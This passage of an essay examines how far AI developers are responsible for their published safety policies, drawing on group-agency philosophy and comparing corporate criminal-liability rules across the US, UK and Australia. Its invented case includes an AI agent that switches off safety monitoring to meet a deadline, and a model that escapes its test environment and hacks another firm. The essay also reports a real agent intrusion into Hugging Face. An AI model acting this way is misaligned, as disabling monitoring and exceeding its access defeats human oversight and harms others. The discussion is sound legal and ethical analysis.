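A company can be responsible for a release even if its safety experts do not control the outcome. If the leaders hear the experts' recommendation to delay, think it over and release the model anyway, the company has exercised its control, perhaps badly, and the recommendation makes it harder for the company to plead ignorance. But if the leaders agreed that the risk was unacceptable and nobody had the power to stop the launch, the company would lack control over that release, though it could still be to blame for organising itself so badly.

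Competition still leaves a developer a choice, even if a rival will take some of its customers when it holds its model back. Pettit distinguishes acting intentionally from acting voluntarily. In the stronger of his two senses of "voluntarily", I act voluntarily only if I have at least one comparatively acceptable alternative. Someone whom a gunman forces to hurt another person has no such alternative, so they act intentionally but not voluntarily. A developer that would lose some sales by holding its model back does have one.

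Bankruptcy is a closer analogy for death, but still a poor one. In *Group agents and moral status*, Lovett and Riedener imagine a lawyer for Standard Oil, the American oil monopoly, arguing that a court must not break the company up because it has the same right to life as a person. They think the argument is misguided because, although we may have reason not to destroy organisations on a whim, we do not owe them the protection we owe human beings. If that is right, a threat to a company's existence excuses much less than a threat to a person's life. The people who would lose their jobs and savings still matter, but as part of what the company has to weigh.

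Collins and Lawford-Smith hold that moral duties bind companies and individuals with the same strength. People sometimes have to give up projects that are central to their lives because the projects would hurt others, so on this view a company's founding purpose doesn't exempt it either. Collins and Lawford-Smith reject two arguments about an oil company that could switch to green energy. The first is that if the company exists to find oil, perhaps morality can't demand that it stop looking. The same could be argued of a company founded to build advanced AI. The second is that morality can demand more of companies than of people, because an oil company that gave up its purpose would feel no despair or loss.

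A more serious argument is that if careful developers hold back, careless ones will take the lead. This may be a good reason to release a model in some circumstances, but only a company with a choice can act on it. OpenAI's escape clause presupposes such a choice, since the company examines a rival's release and then decides whether to relax its own requirements. In most cases, then, competition makes restraint harder but leaves the company in control of what it does. If restraint is hard enough, the company can deserve less blame for abandoning it, but this excuse is weaker if the company knew about its competitors when it published the policy.

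### When a founder dominates the company

Pettit concedes that a group controlled by one member may really be one powerful person with helpers. This becomes a practical problem if one founder can settle every question at an AI developer, including what its safety policy says and whether anyone follows it. In Pettit's terms, such a company takes over the founder's ready-made voice, while most groups have to construct their own. Collins and Lawford-Smith are more permissive and list dictatorship among the rules by which a group might decide. But they also require the group to process reasons differently from any one member, and it is hard to see how a company run on its founder's snap judgments could do that.

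Pettit expects a group agent to keep its way of revising its attitudes when its personnel change. This suggests a way to test whether the company is an agent, which the founder's title or share of the votes will not settle. We can ask what would happen if the founder were ill for six months. If staff would go on testing models and someone would hold back one that failed, the company has a commitment of its own, even though the founder could override it. If everyone would wait for the founder to return, the policy is in substance a statement of what the founder intends, and the founder should answer for it personally. Blaming only the company would let the founder shift responsibility onto people who had no say in the decision.

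In an intermediate case, a founder might leave safety decisions to the normal procedure for years and then overrule it once to save an important launch. The company would still be responsible for the policy, because its procedures had been carrying it out, and for the breach, because its staff went along with the founder's order. But the founder would deserve most of the blame for the breach.

### When safety and product staff pull in opposite directions

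An AI company can be an agent even if its safety staff want to delay a model that its product staff want to release. Acme also has aims that can conflict. If clean production turned out to be very expensive, Acme might weaken its environmental commitment, and Björnsson and Hess treat such adjustments as a sign that it is rational. Similarly, an AI developer that weakens its safety policy under commercial pressure may be behaving as an agent with two aims would, which makes it easier to hold the company responsible for the change.

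Problems arise when a company's departments conflict and nothing resolves the conflict. For example, the safety department might publish a promise that outside experts will test every model before release, while the product department works to a launch schedule that leaves no time for testing. On Collins and Lawford-Smith's account of how groups make promises, the company has made a promise only if its procedure produces both a decision to commit the company and a decision that someone will announce the commitment. That person must then make the announcement partly because of the decision, and without exceeding their role.

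If the leadership approved the policy, the company made the promise, even if the product staff never agreed with it. The company can't excuse a breach by saying that one department didn't know what another had published, because the company was responsible for informing its departments. If the safety department acted alone, then on this account the company made no promise, and the people who published the statement are responsible for misleading the public.

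But the leaders can't rely on that for long. Björnsson and Hess argue that a company can acquire commitments informally, even through members who break its rules, if the commitments come to guide what it does. Once the leaders know about the policy, leave it on the company's website and let staff follow it, they will find it hard to deny that the policy is the company's.

### When new leaders inherit the policy

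Suppose a developer publishes a policy in spring, replaces its chief executive and most of its board in summer, and breaks the policy in autumn. The new leaders can truthfully say that they never promised anything. The company can truthfully say this only if it is no longer the company that published the policy.

Collins and Lawford-Smith adapt two tests of personal identity to groups. The psychological test requires the right connection between earlier and later beliefs, desires and decisions. A company keeps those that past members gave it until later decisions replace them. The physical test requires a substantial number of members to stay on while others come and go, so a group can survive replacing everyone as long as it does not do so all at once. A developer that changes its leaders but keeps most of its staff and records passes both tests. If the new leaders repeal an earlier policy,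 the company has changed its mind, which is possible only if it is the same company that adopted the policy.

We already treat promises made to organisations as surviving a change of staff. In an example from Lovett and Riedener, you promise the University of Oxford that you will set up a graduate programme by October. You still seem to owe the university the programme even if everyone who was there when you promised has since left. They ultimately trace this duty to the interests of the university's members and deny that the university itself has claims on us. But whatever explains the practice, it would be very one-sided if organisations could hold people to old promises after a change of staff but no longer had to keep their own.

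The new leaders' personal responsibility is a separate matter. Amy Sepinwall, whose view Hasnas describes and opposes, argues that executives can deserve blame for a company's wrongs even if they took no part in them, much as all four runners in a relay lose their medals when one of them has taken drugs. But her argument applies only to executives who were in place at the time. If the old leaders published the policy without meaning it, they are responsible for that deception, while their successors are responsible only for what the company does with the policy under their leadership.

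It is harder to say whether a company's commitments survive a merger. Collins and Lawford-Smith give the example of a corporation that makes a promise just before a larger one absorbs it. They describe two views of what happens to duties to repair past wrongs after a merger or split, without choosing between them. Either the later company inherits the duty because it is continuous with the earlier one, even if the two are not identical, or it does not inherit the duty. For safety policies, inheritance seems the better rule when the buyer keeps the developer's models and staff. Otherwise, a developer could escape its commitments by selling itself to a new company with the same people in it.

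A company can also remain the same agent but lose the ability to do what it said it would. If new leaders dismiss the whole testing team, the developer may be unable to run the tests its policy requires, but it can be blamed for causing that inability.

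## How criminal law finds intent in a company

For most serious crimes, a prosecutor has to prove an act and a state of mind, called mens rea (Latin for "guilty mind"). The required state of mind may be intent, knowledge of certain facts, or recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and taking it without good reason. Someone who takes another person's umbrella by mistake does not commit theft, because they did not intend to steal. US federal statutes often punish only "willful" violations, which usually means that the defendant knew of a legal duty and meant to break it. Many minor regulatory offences require no mens rea.

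Courts decide whether a company had criminal intent by using attribution rules, which determine whose acts and state of mind count as the company's. They do this without first settling the philosophical question of whether a company can have a mind. The rules differ so much between countries that the same facts can make a company guilty in one but not in another.

Suppose an AI developer's safety policy forbids staff to test its most capable models without monitoring. An engineer with a deadline switches off the monitoring and tests one of these models overnight. Another team has records showing that the model has escaped from similar test environments. The engineer has never seen the records, the other team doesn't know about the test, and the board knows about neither. During the test, the model breaks into another firm's computers.

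Breaking a company's own policy is not in itself a crime, so suppose also that a statute creates two offences. The minor offence is deliberately running an unmonitored test of an advanced model. The serious offence is doing so knowing that the model can escape. The engineer has committed the minor offence but not the serious one. Whether the company has committed either depends on the attribution rule.

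### The American rule: any employee will do

Federal courts in the United States use a rule called respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". If an employee, even a fairly junior one, commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, the company has committed it too.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this approach in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909). The railroad had published a rate of 23 cents per hundred pounds for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit. Its traffic managers agreed to refund five cents of that to keep a Detroit dealer from shipping its sugar by water. The Elkins Act, a federal statute, prohibited such rebates. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager $6,000 and the railroad $108,000.

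The railroad objected that the fine punished innocent shareholders, and that neither they nor the directors had authorised a crime. The Court reasoned that civil law already made employers pay for harm their employees did in the course of their work, even against orders, and that extending this rule to crime was only one step more. Its main reason was that the railroads profited from rebates, and the government had been unable to stop the rebates while it could punish only individuals. The Court accepted that companies cannot commit some crimes, but it saw no difficulty in convicting them of purposely doing what a statute forbids.

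A company's written policy gives it little protection under this rule. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972), hotels in Portland, Oregon, had helped set up an association to attract conventions. They agreed to buy less from suppliers who refused to contribute to it, which was an illegal boycott. One of the hotel companies, Western International Hotels, had a policy of choosing suppliers only on price, quality and service. The manager of its Portland hotel and his assistant had also twice told the purchasing agent to stay out of the boycott. The agent threatened a supplier anyway, and later said he had done it out of anger at the supplier's representative.

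The court upheld the company's conviction. It reasoned that owners press their managers for profit, and that employees under such pressure are unlikely to take seriously general instructions to obey the law. A company therefore could not escape liability by issuing instructions unless it also enforced them "by means commensurate with the obvious risks". The jury's acquittal of the hotel's manager did not clear the company. The court added that it is easier to hold a company liable for an offence like this one, which requires no specific intent to break the law. Other federal courts have since applied the rule to other kinds of crime.

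In the invented case, the company is guilty of the minor offence because running tests was part of the engineer's job and the deadline was the company's. The policy doesn't give a jury a reason to acquit, but it might still help the company, since American prosecutors consider a firm's compliance programme when deciding whether to bring charges, and judges consider it when setting a fine.

The serious offence is harder to prove because respondeat superior ordinarily requires that one employee committed the whole crime, including having the required mental state. No single employee did so here, since the engineer did not know of the danger and the people who knew did nothing illegal.

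### Adding up what employees know

Some American courts have closed this gap by treating a company as knowing everything its employees collectively know. As the law firm Covington explains in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), lawyers usually trace this collective knowledge doctrine to the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), although earlier courts had considered the idea.

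Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer called James McDonough handed a teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and collected more than $10,000 in cash in a single sum. The bank filed no reports until after it received a grand jury subpoena. At trial, the judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew from their work, so that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it.

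The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it merely for poor internal communication. The First Circuit replied that large companies divide up their work and their information, and that a company can't claim innocence on the grounds that no single employee had all the information. The argument is clearly persuasive when applied to AI developers, where one team may test for dangerous capabilities, another may run the training and a third may deal with customers.

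But the bank's crime also required willfulness, and the judge did not let the jury find this just by adding up what employees knew. The jury had to find either that an employee had willfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. To judge indifference, it could consider whether the bank had taught its staff the law and checked that they followed it, and how it had carried out its own stated policies. If the statute in the invented case required willfulness, the prosecutor would therefore need more than the other team's records. Evidence that managers had known for months that engineers were switching off the monitoring would be much more useful.

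The bank's internal documents also helped to convict it. In a memo to branch managers and in the branch manual, the bank had instructed staff to add up a customer's transactions, and the court treated these instructions as proof that the bank knew such withdrawals were reportable. A safety policy could have the same effect, because a developer that has publicly explained why unmonitored tests are dangerous will struggle to argue later that it didn't know about the danger.

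The case is weaker support for the doctrine than its reputation suggests. A former teller testified that a head teller knew a withdrawal was reportable but chose not to report it because McDonough was "a good customer". If the jury believed this, it could have found that one employee knew all the relevant facts, without combining what several employees knew. But the same jury acquitted the head teller of aiding the offence, so it is hard to say which theory persuaded it.

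Other courts have been more reluctant. The D.C. Circuit (2010) heard a civil case against a company that had advised the US nuclear regulator while also working for firms with an interest in the advice. The government accused the company of fraud for claiming payment without disclosing the conflict. Under the False Claims Act, a false claim must be made knowingly, which includes recklessly. The court rejected a jury instruction much like the one in the bank's trial. It objected to proving knowledge from "scraps of innocent knowledge" held by different officials, as the law firm Crowell & Moring quoted in *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010).

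Prosecutors still use the doctrine. In 2010 a Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people. ABC News' *California Utility Guilty Of Obstructing Investigators* (2016) reported that a jury convicted the company of obstructing the investigation and of five of eleven pipeline safety charges, including one for deliberately not classifying a gas line as high risk. According to NYU's *What Does A Corporation Have to "Know" To Be Criminally Prosecuted?*, prosecutors used a theory of collective knowledge to win these convictions, which required knowing and willful violations. The penalty was $3 million, the legal maximum according to the Justice Department's *PG&E Ordered to Develop Compliance and Ethics Program*, so for a large utility the conviction itself was probably the heavier punishment.

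In the invented case, the developer is guilty of the serious offence if the court accepts collective knowledge. The engineer knew that the test was unmonitored and the other team knew that the model could escape, so the company would count as knowing both. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a court could not combine these two innocent pieces of knowledge to find that the company had guilty knowledge.

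### The English rule: only certain people count

English courts traditionally applied a much narrower test, the identification doctrine, under which a company had a guilty mind only if someone who represented its "directing mind and will" had one. In practice, these people were the directors and a few senior officers to whom they had delegated real power.

The leading case is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price and then charged a customer the full price, because the manager had not checked what was on the shelves. The law gave Tesco a defence if it had taken proper care and the fault was another person's. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided that the manager of one shop among hundreds was "another person" and not the company. Tesco also had a sensible system for supervising its shops, so the court cleared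 it.

This makes large companies harder to convict than small ones. If the founder of a three-person start-up ran the unmonitored test, the company would be guilty of the minor offence, while a developer with thousands of staff is innocent of both offences because its board knew nothing. The rule also gives directors a reason not to ask questions.

The Privy Council, a British court that then heard final appeals from New Zealand, loosened the doctrine in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995). Two investment managers at Meridian had bought a large stake in a New Zealand company without telling the board. New Zealand law required investors to disclose such a stake as soon as they knew they had it. Lord Hoffmann held that the court should choose an attribution rule that suited the statute's purpose. Investors could easily avoid disclosure if only the board's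 knowledge counted, so he counted the knowledge of the manager who made the purchase.

In the invented case, a court that followed *Meridian* might decide that a law against unmonitored tests would be useless unless it covered the people who run them. It could then convict the developer of the minor offence. A conviction for the serious offence would still be doubtful, because the court would also need a reason to count the other team's knowledge as the developer's.

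Parliament has now replaced much of this with a test based on senior managers. As the law firm HSF Kramer explains in *Corporate criminal liability*, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 introduced the test from 26 December 2023, but only for economic crimes such as fraud. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June 2026, extended it to every criminal offence. A company is now guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority.

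Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that a senior manager is someone who plays a significant part in decisions about how to run the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or who actually manages them. Job titles don't decide this, so the head of the small group that trains a developer's main model might well qualify, even with a modest official rank. O'Melveny's *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) points out that the law also applies to some companies from outside the United Kingdom. This matters because most leading AI developers are American.

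Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) notes that the new test has no compliance defence, so a good policy does not protect a company, and that a company can be liable even when it is the victim of its own manager's crime. In an earlier series of British offences, such as failing to prevent bribery, the company's fault is that it did not stop the crime, and it can defend itself by showing that it had proper procedures. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) treats section 250 as the culmination of that series, but section 250 is harsher because it lacks this defence.

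The engineer in the invented case probably isn't a senior manager, so the developer is still innocent of both offences. If the head of testing had ordered the engineer to skip the monitoring, the developer would be guilty of the minor offence, whatever its policy said. It would be guilty of the serious one only if the head of testing also knew about the danger, because the test requires one senior manager to have committed the offence and doesn't allow different people's knowledge to be combined.

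### Looking at the organisation

All these rules start with individuals, even when they add individuals together. Australian law has gone furthest in looking at the organisation itself. Under the federal Criminal Code of 1995, a company has the required intent, knowledge or recklessness if it authorised or permitted the offence, which a prosecutor can prove in four ways. Two of them, like the rules above, depend on what the board or a senior manager did. In the other two, the prosecutor shows that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law in question, or that the company failed to create a culture that required people to obey it.

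The Code's definition of culture covers attitudes, rules and actual practice, either in the company as a whole or in the part where the offence took place. A written policy is therefore evidence, but contrary practice can outweigh it. Another factor under the Code is whether the employee had reasonable grounds to believe that a senior manager would have approved the offence.

In the invented case, the verdict depends on facts that don't matter under the other rules. Suppose that teams at this developer often switched off monitoring before a deadline, and that managers noticed and said nothing. The company is then guilty of the minor offence because its culture tolerated it. If the company normally disciplined people for such things and the engineer hid what happened, it is not guilty. To convict the company of the serious offence, prosecutors would have to prove that its culture tolerated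 testing models despite known dangers, which is much harder. Prosecutors have rarely used the culture provisions, perhaps because a culture is difficult to prove beyond reasonable doubt.

The American law professor Pamela Bucy proposed something similar in 1991. Under her standard, a company is guilty only if it has an "ethos" that encouraged its employees to commit the crime. A jury would look at how the board supervised the business, what goals the company set, how it trained and monitored staff, what it paid bonuses for and how it reacted to the offence. An engineer's bonus for meeting the deadline would count against the developer, and a prompt and honest internal investigation would count in its favour. A company that had honestly tried to prevent the crime would be acquitted under Bucy's standard but could still be convicted under respondeat superior.

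The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant thinks the law can be more precise than "culture" or "ethos". On her theory, which she calls systems intentionality, a company reveals its state of mind in its systems of conduct, policies and practices as they work in reality. She argues that because a system is a way of achieving something, a court can work out what a company intends from what its system is set up to do, without first finding a guilty individual.

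The theory gained considerable support in the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which offered online vocational courses. The government lent students the money for their fees and paid it directly to the college. Recruiters sometimes signed up people who were unsuitable or did not understand what they were agreeing to, so the college telephoned new students before enrolling them and withdrew those who never took part. In 2015 it dropped both safeguards, and many people ended up with debts for courses they never studied. As Neilson (2024) reported in *High Court decision a 'game changer' for corporate fraudsters*, the college failed to overturn a finding that it had acted unconscionably when it removed the safeguards to get more government funding.

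How much of Bant's theory the court accepted is less clear than some commentary suggests. *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, describes the court as finding that companies think and act directly through their systems. According to the legal scholar Ben Chester Cheong, one of the seven judges, Gordon, expressly adopted a systems approach. Two others supported the relevant reasoning, and a fourth, Edelman, wrote a separate account. These four judges form a majority, but they did not all endorse a single statement of the theory.

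It was also a civil case about consumer protection. The law firm Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* takes the decision to mean that a company need not intend a particular harm if its system created a foreseeable risk of it and the harm then happened. That may be fair to consumers, but creating a foreseeable risk of harm is not the same as intending it, and in a criminal case the prosecution may have to prove intent. In an email to other lawyers, *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability* (2024), Bant herself wrote only that the judges' reasoning "arguably" extends to civil and criminal law generally.

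In the invented case, a court using Bant's theory would examine whether one engineer acting alone could switch off the monitoring, whether the schedule left time for it, and whether records of dangerous behaviour reached the people running tests. If the software let anyone disable monitoring with one click, and half of all overnight tests ran without it, the company had a system of unmonitored testing, even if its policy required monitoring. A single lapse in a system that normally worked would show nothing about the company's intentions. The theory is harder to apply to the serious offence, because a system that keeps the two teams apart may show that the company didn't care what its engineers knew, which looks more like recklessness than knowledge.

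Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, suggested a simpler approach in "Corporate Criminal Minds" (2016). He argued that jurors should infer a company's state of mind much as they infer a person's, from everything the company did and all the information it had. In the invented case, they would imagine one person who wrote a rule against unmonitored tests, filed away evidence of the danger, and then broke the rule to meet a deadline. Many jurors would call that person reckless, but fewer would be sure they knew of the danger at the time. The approach is easy to understand, but juries might reach very different verdicts on the same facts.

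The table shows the likely results for the developer under each rule.

| Rule | Whose state of mind counts | What the written policy does | Minor offence (unmonitored test) | Serious offence (knowing of the danger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior | Any employee acting within the job | No defence | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Collective knowledge | All employees together | Can help to prove knowledge | Guilty | Guilty, where courts accept the doctrine |
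| Identification doctrine | Directors and top officers | May show that the company took care | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| *Meridian* | Whoever the statute's purpose requires | Depends on the statute | Possibly guilty | Doubtful |
| Senior manager test | Any one senior manager | No defence | Not guilty, unless a senior manager took part | Not guilty, unless that manager also knew |
| Australian corporate culture | The board, a senior manager or the culture | Counts as evidence, alongside practice | Guilty if managers tolerated such tests | Harder to prove |
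| Bucy's ethos | The organisation | Counts if the company enforced it | Guilty if the ethos encouraged it | Harder to prove |
| Systems intentionality | The organisation's working systems | Counts if it was part of how testing worked | Guilty if unmonitored tests were normal | Doubtful |
| Diamantis's jury inference | The company, judged like a person | Part of the whole picture | Probably guilty | Uncertain |

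### When an AI agent does the work

Now suppose that instead of running the test, the engineer asks an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to have the results ready by morning. The agent has access to all the company's files and reads the other team's records. It works out that it can't finish in time with the monitoring on, so it switches the monitoring off and runs the test.

If the agent were a human employee, the prosecution would have a stronger case than in the original example. A single employee would have broken the rule while knowing of the danger, so the developer would be guilty of the serious offence under respondeat superior. Because the agent is software, the developer may be guilty of neither the serious offence nor the lesser one. Current rules attribute acts and knowledge to a company through people, and the software is not an agent in the legal sense, which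 means a person who acts for someone else with their authority. The engineer is a person, but did not intend an unmonitored test or know about the danger.

Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Developers are using AI agents for a growing share of their work, so courts that look only for a guilty employee will find one less often.

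Diamantis has proposed treating some software as if it were an employee. In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis (2021) argues that the law treats an employee's acts as the company's because the company controls its employees and benefits from their work, which also makes it best placed to correct them when they misbehave. He argues that the same reasons apply to the company's algorithms. In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) turns this into a test. A company "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. If an employed algorithm causes criminal or civil harm, the company is liable just as it would be for a human employee. Without this rule, he warns, companies can reduce their liability by automating.

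This is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the railroad, which likewise profited from its traffic managers' acts and gave them the power to act. It would also resolve the invented case, because the developer plainly controls the agent and benefits from its work.

The proposal's most serious difficulty concerns mens rea. Control and benefit can explain why the agent's act counts as the company's, but the serious offence also requires knowledge. Respondeat superior attributes an employee's guilty mind to the company, and it is unclear whether software has one. A court could instead ask whether the agent used the information in choosing what to do. That test would work fairly well here, since the agent had the records in front of it when it switched off the monitoring. But if a court counted every file an agent had read as something the company knows, a company whose agents read its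 entire archives would be held to know facts that no person there could have been expected to notice.

Two companies can also share control. If a bank rents an AI agent from a developer and connects it to the bank's accounts, both companies partly control the agent and benefit from it. The law has long dealt with workers whom one firm lends to another, so it may be able to handle this. A worse problem is that a developer could escape liability by giving up control, for instance by releasing a model for anyone to download and modify, which might make the model more dangerous.

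The law also may not need a new kind of employee. Tara Brady, a law student, asks in *Beyond Respondeat Superior* whether AI is merely a tool or functions as an employee. If it is a tool, courts can ask whether the people who used it took proper care, as they would with a crane. This works for many accidents, but it fits badly when the tool chooses between several ways of doing a job and picks an illegal one that nobody suggested. Diamantis (2023) does not think the matter is settled either. *Vicarious Liability for AI* sets out what any such rule should achieve, from good outcomes to a realistic chance of adoption, and concludes that most of the available models fail.

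Bant's theory avoids part of the problem because it does not need an employee. A company's AI agents are part of its systems, so a court could look at what the company had set them up to do and what it let them do. The theory works best for recurring conduct. If agents at the developer routinely switched off monitoring to save time and the company left them running, it would be reasonable to call this the company's way of testing. It would be less reasonable if an agent did it once, in a way nobody had foreseen.

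### The Florida investigation

By autumn 2026, no court had applied any of these rules to a frontier AI developer in a reported criminal case, but Florida was considering charges against OpenAI. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened an investigation of the company and later expanded it to cover possible criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). He also filed a civil suit against OpenAI on 1 June 2026 and added to it in late September, when the criminal investigation was still open and no charges had been reported. California's later suit over the Hugging Face attack is also civil.

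In *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026), Perry reported that Uthmeier had called for new laws imposing criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in criminal activity. He may have wanted only clearer rules or heavier penalties, but existing law can also make these companies hard to prosecute. If a chatbot helps a user plan a crime, a prosecutor who relies on ordinary attribution has to find an employee who had the necessary state of mind, and usually no employee has read the conversation. A statute could avoid this by punishing the company for failing to prevent such help, as British bribery law punishes companies for failing to prevent bribery, and the court would not have to decide what the chatbot knew.

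### Where legal intent is a fiction

A company can be guilty under respondeat superior without being a group agent in Pettit's sense. The rule applies to a business with one owner and one employee, and it applies even when most of the organisation is trying to prevent what the employee does. At the Portland hotel, both company policy and the manager's orders were against the boycott. If the hotel normally followed its policy, French and Pettit would both have reason to say that the company intended to stay out of the boycott and that the purchasing agent defied it. The court still attributed the boycott to the company, mainly to make owners supervise their staff more closely.

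The company's intent here is a fiction that the law adopts because it is useful to treat one person's state of mind as the company's. Without it, the railroads might have gone on paying rebates. But a conviction that rests on this fiction is little evidence of what the company as a whole was trying to do. In *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz* (2010), Hasnas, who opposes punishing companies at all, calls the 1909 decision a serious mistake.

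On Pettit's account, an agent acts on its representations of the world. Collective knowledge does not fit that account in the invented case, though it may look more like a group's attitude because no individual has it. Nobody put the two pieces of information together, so they had no joint effect on anything the developer did. Saying that the developer "knew" amounts to blaming it for not bringing them together. That may be a good reason to punish it, but a law requiring developers to pass on evidence of danger would express the complaint more accurately.

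The identification doctrine comes closer to a theory of group agency, because it resembles Hobbes's idea that a group can let a spokesperson decide for it. The doctrine has the same weakness as French's reliance on official structure. A board can sincerely adopt a policy that the company does not follow, and a court that looks only at the board will miss this.

Culture and systems tests have most in common with theories of group agency. They depend on what an organisation reliably does, and whether it would keep doing it with different people in the same posts. Most of the evidence is the kind an interpretivist such as Tollefsen would want, including how the company allocates its time, whom it rewards and what happens when someone breaks a rule. By these standards, a developer whose staff routinely skip monitoring intends to test without it, even if its directors would be shocked to learn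 this. If a developer enforces its monitoring policy, it still intends to monitor its tests even when one engineer fails to.

Even these tests cover only a company's state of mind at the time it acted. A developer may intend in March to monitor its tests, change its policy in April and stop monitoring in May without ever having a guilty mind, because changing one's plans is not generally a crime.

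## Reporting, avowing and pledging an intention

A company that changes its plans may commit no crime, but it can still wrong someone if it had promised to keep to them. Whether a safety policy contains a promise depends partly on which excuses the company gave up by publishing it. Pettit points out that people who say what they intend and then do something else have two ready ways to protect their reputation for honesty. They can say that they misread their own mind and never really had the intention, or that they had it and later changed their mind. He uses these excuses to distinguish three ways of stating an attitude:

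- A report leaves both excuses open. The speaker describes their own mind much as they might describe someone else's.
- An avowal gives up the excuse of having misread one's own mind, but keeps the excuse of having changed it.
- A pledge gives up both excuses.

"I seem to be leaning towards coming to your party" is a report, "I intend to come" is normally an avowal, and "You can count on me to come" is a pledge. A speaker who gives up an excuse has more to lose if the statement turns out to be misleading, so listeners have more reason to believe it.

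A person can have a good excuse for breaking even a pledge. Someone who breaks a leg on the way to the party has not misled anyone. In *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, the philosopher Alida Liberman (2019) lists impossibility, a more important obligation and reliance on false information among the good excuses for breaking a promise. Exhaustion is not a good excuse if the person could still have come.

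### Why a company always at least avows

Pettit thinks a company's authorised statements about its own attitudes can never be mere reports. Because these statements settle what the company intends, its leaders cannot later offer the excuse that they misread the evidence about its intentions.

This applies only to authorised statements about attitudes. A press officer who garbles a board decision has merely misreported it. A sentence such as "our staff test every model twice" describes what people do, so it can be mistaken like any other description.

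The case is harder if the leaders approve a policy in good faith and the staff carry on as before. The leaders may then say they thought the company would follow the policy, which sounds like the excuse of having misread its mind. Pettit could answer that it was their job to make the declaration true. They failed to organise the company, which is different from lacking self-knowledge and is a weak excuse.

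### Why a company cannot pledge its beliefs

A company can avow a belief but, on Pettit's account, it cannot pledge one. Beliefs are supposed to follow evidence, and the company does not control what the evidence will show. It cannot pledge desires either, if they depend on features of the world that make something attractive. It can pledge an intention because it can decide to keep it.

This creates a gap in if-then commitments, which combine a belief with an intention. Suppose a developer pledges not to release any model it judges capable of helping a novice make a biological weapon, unless certain safeguards are in place. In March its staff judge that a new model can do this. In April, after further tests, they judge that it cannot, and the company releases the model without the safeguards. The company has not broken its pledge, because the condition no longer holds. In Liberman's example,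 someone who promises a picnic if the sun shines owes no apology for staying at home when it is cloudy, and need not even take the promise into account.

A changed judgment releases the developer only if the judgment is honest. If its leaders wanted to launch the model and kept asking for new assessments until they got a convenient one, they were not following the evidence. But outsiders can rarely tell whether a change of judgment is honest, especially when the company relies on holistic judgment.

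The leaders might instead accept that the model is dangerous but decide that holding it back is no longer wise. They would then have changed their minds about the promised action, and by pledging they gave up the right to use that as an excuse. Liberman describes a political candidate who promises one policy and then reasonably comes to believe that the opposite policy is much better. The candidate breaks the promise by switching, even if switching turns out to be right.

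A company can narrow the gap by pledging actions that help form its beliefs. It can pledge to run particular tests, publish the results and let an outside assessor decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can also tie the requirement to a test score, though it may then have to hold back a harmless model because the test was poor.

### Stakes and obligations

To pledge an intention, a company also needs some assurance that it will keep to that intention. Pettit argues that the prospect of a reward can be enough, if the company will gain a great deal from others' complete confidence and from proving that its word is good. For an AI developer, the gain might be the trust of customers, recruits or governments. It might also be a rival's restraint, since Pettit allows a company to make a pledge conditional on others doing their part.

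Pettit uses "commitment" as game theorists do, to mean staking something on the truth of what one says. In ordinary moral talk, a commitment is an obligation owed to someone. Either kind can exist without the other. A developer might deposit $100 million with a bank, to be forfeited if it skips a safety test. If the developer has promised nobody that it will run the test, it can skip the test, lose the money and wrong no one. *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* (Liberman 2020) describes the opposite case, in which a traveller cons people in a remote town out of their cash, promises to repay them and disappears. The traveller has nothing at stake but still owes them the money.

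A stake also works badly if the person who made the promise controls the penalty. When Carmen Trutanich ran for city attorney of Los Angeles in 2008, he promised not to seek higher office during his term, and to buy a full-page newspaper advertisement reading "I AM A LIAR" if he did. He ran for district attorney in 2012, never bought the advertisement and lost heavily. Liberman suggests that Trutanich could have paid the newspaper in advance and authorised it to print the advertisement if he ran.

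AI developers mostly stake their reputations, and the value of a reputation can change. A developer may publish a pledge when trust is valuable and competition is mild, then find that a pause would harm it far more than losing trust would. Its reputation then no longer gives it enough incentive to keep the pledge, but any obligation remains. Pettit's account is therefore better at explaining how a company can make its word credible than why breaking it would wrong someone.

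### What makes a promise binding

Even an ordinary intention has some stability. Liberman draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that intentions are more stable than desires. If you intend to go to a friend's concert tonight, you have settled the matter and should not reopen it without good reason. But if you intended to go only because you had nothing better to do, you can drop the plan when a better offer comes along. Much of what companies announce about their future products is an intention they can drop in the same way.

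Liberman argues that a promise expresses a resolution, meaning an intention especially resistant to revision, and that this resolution is conditional on the other person's acceptance. Someone who says "I promise to come, but I may change my plans if I get a better offer" has not really promised. The same seems true of a developer that undertakes to pause but reserves the right to carry on if pausing becomes inconvenient.

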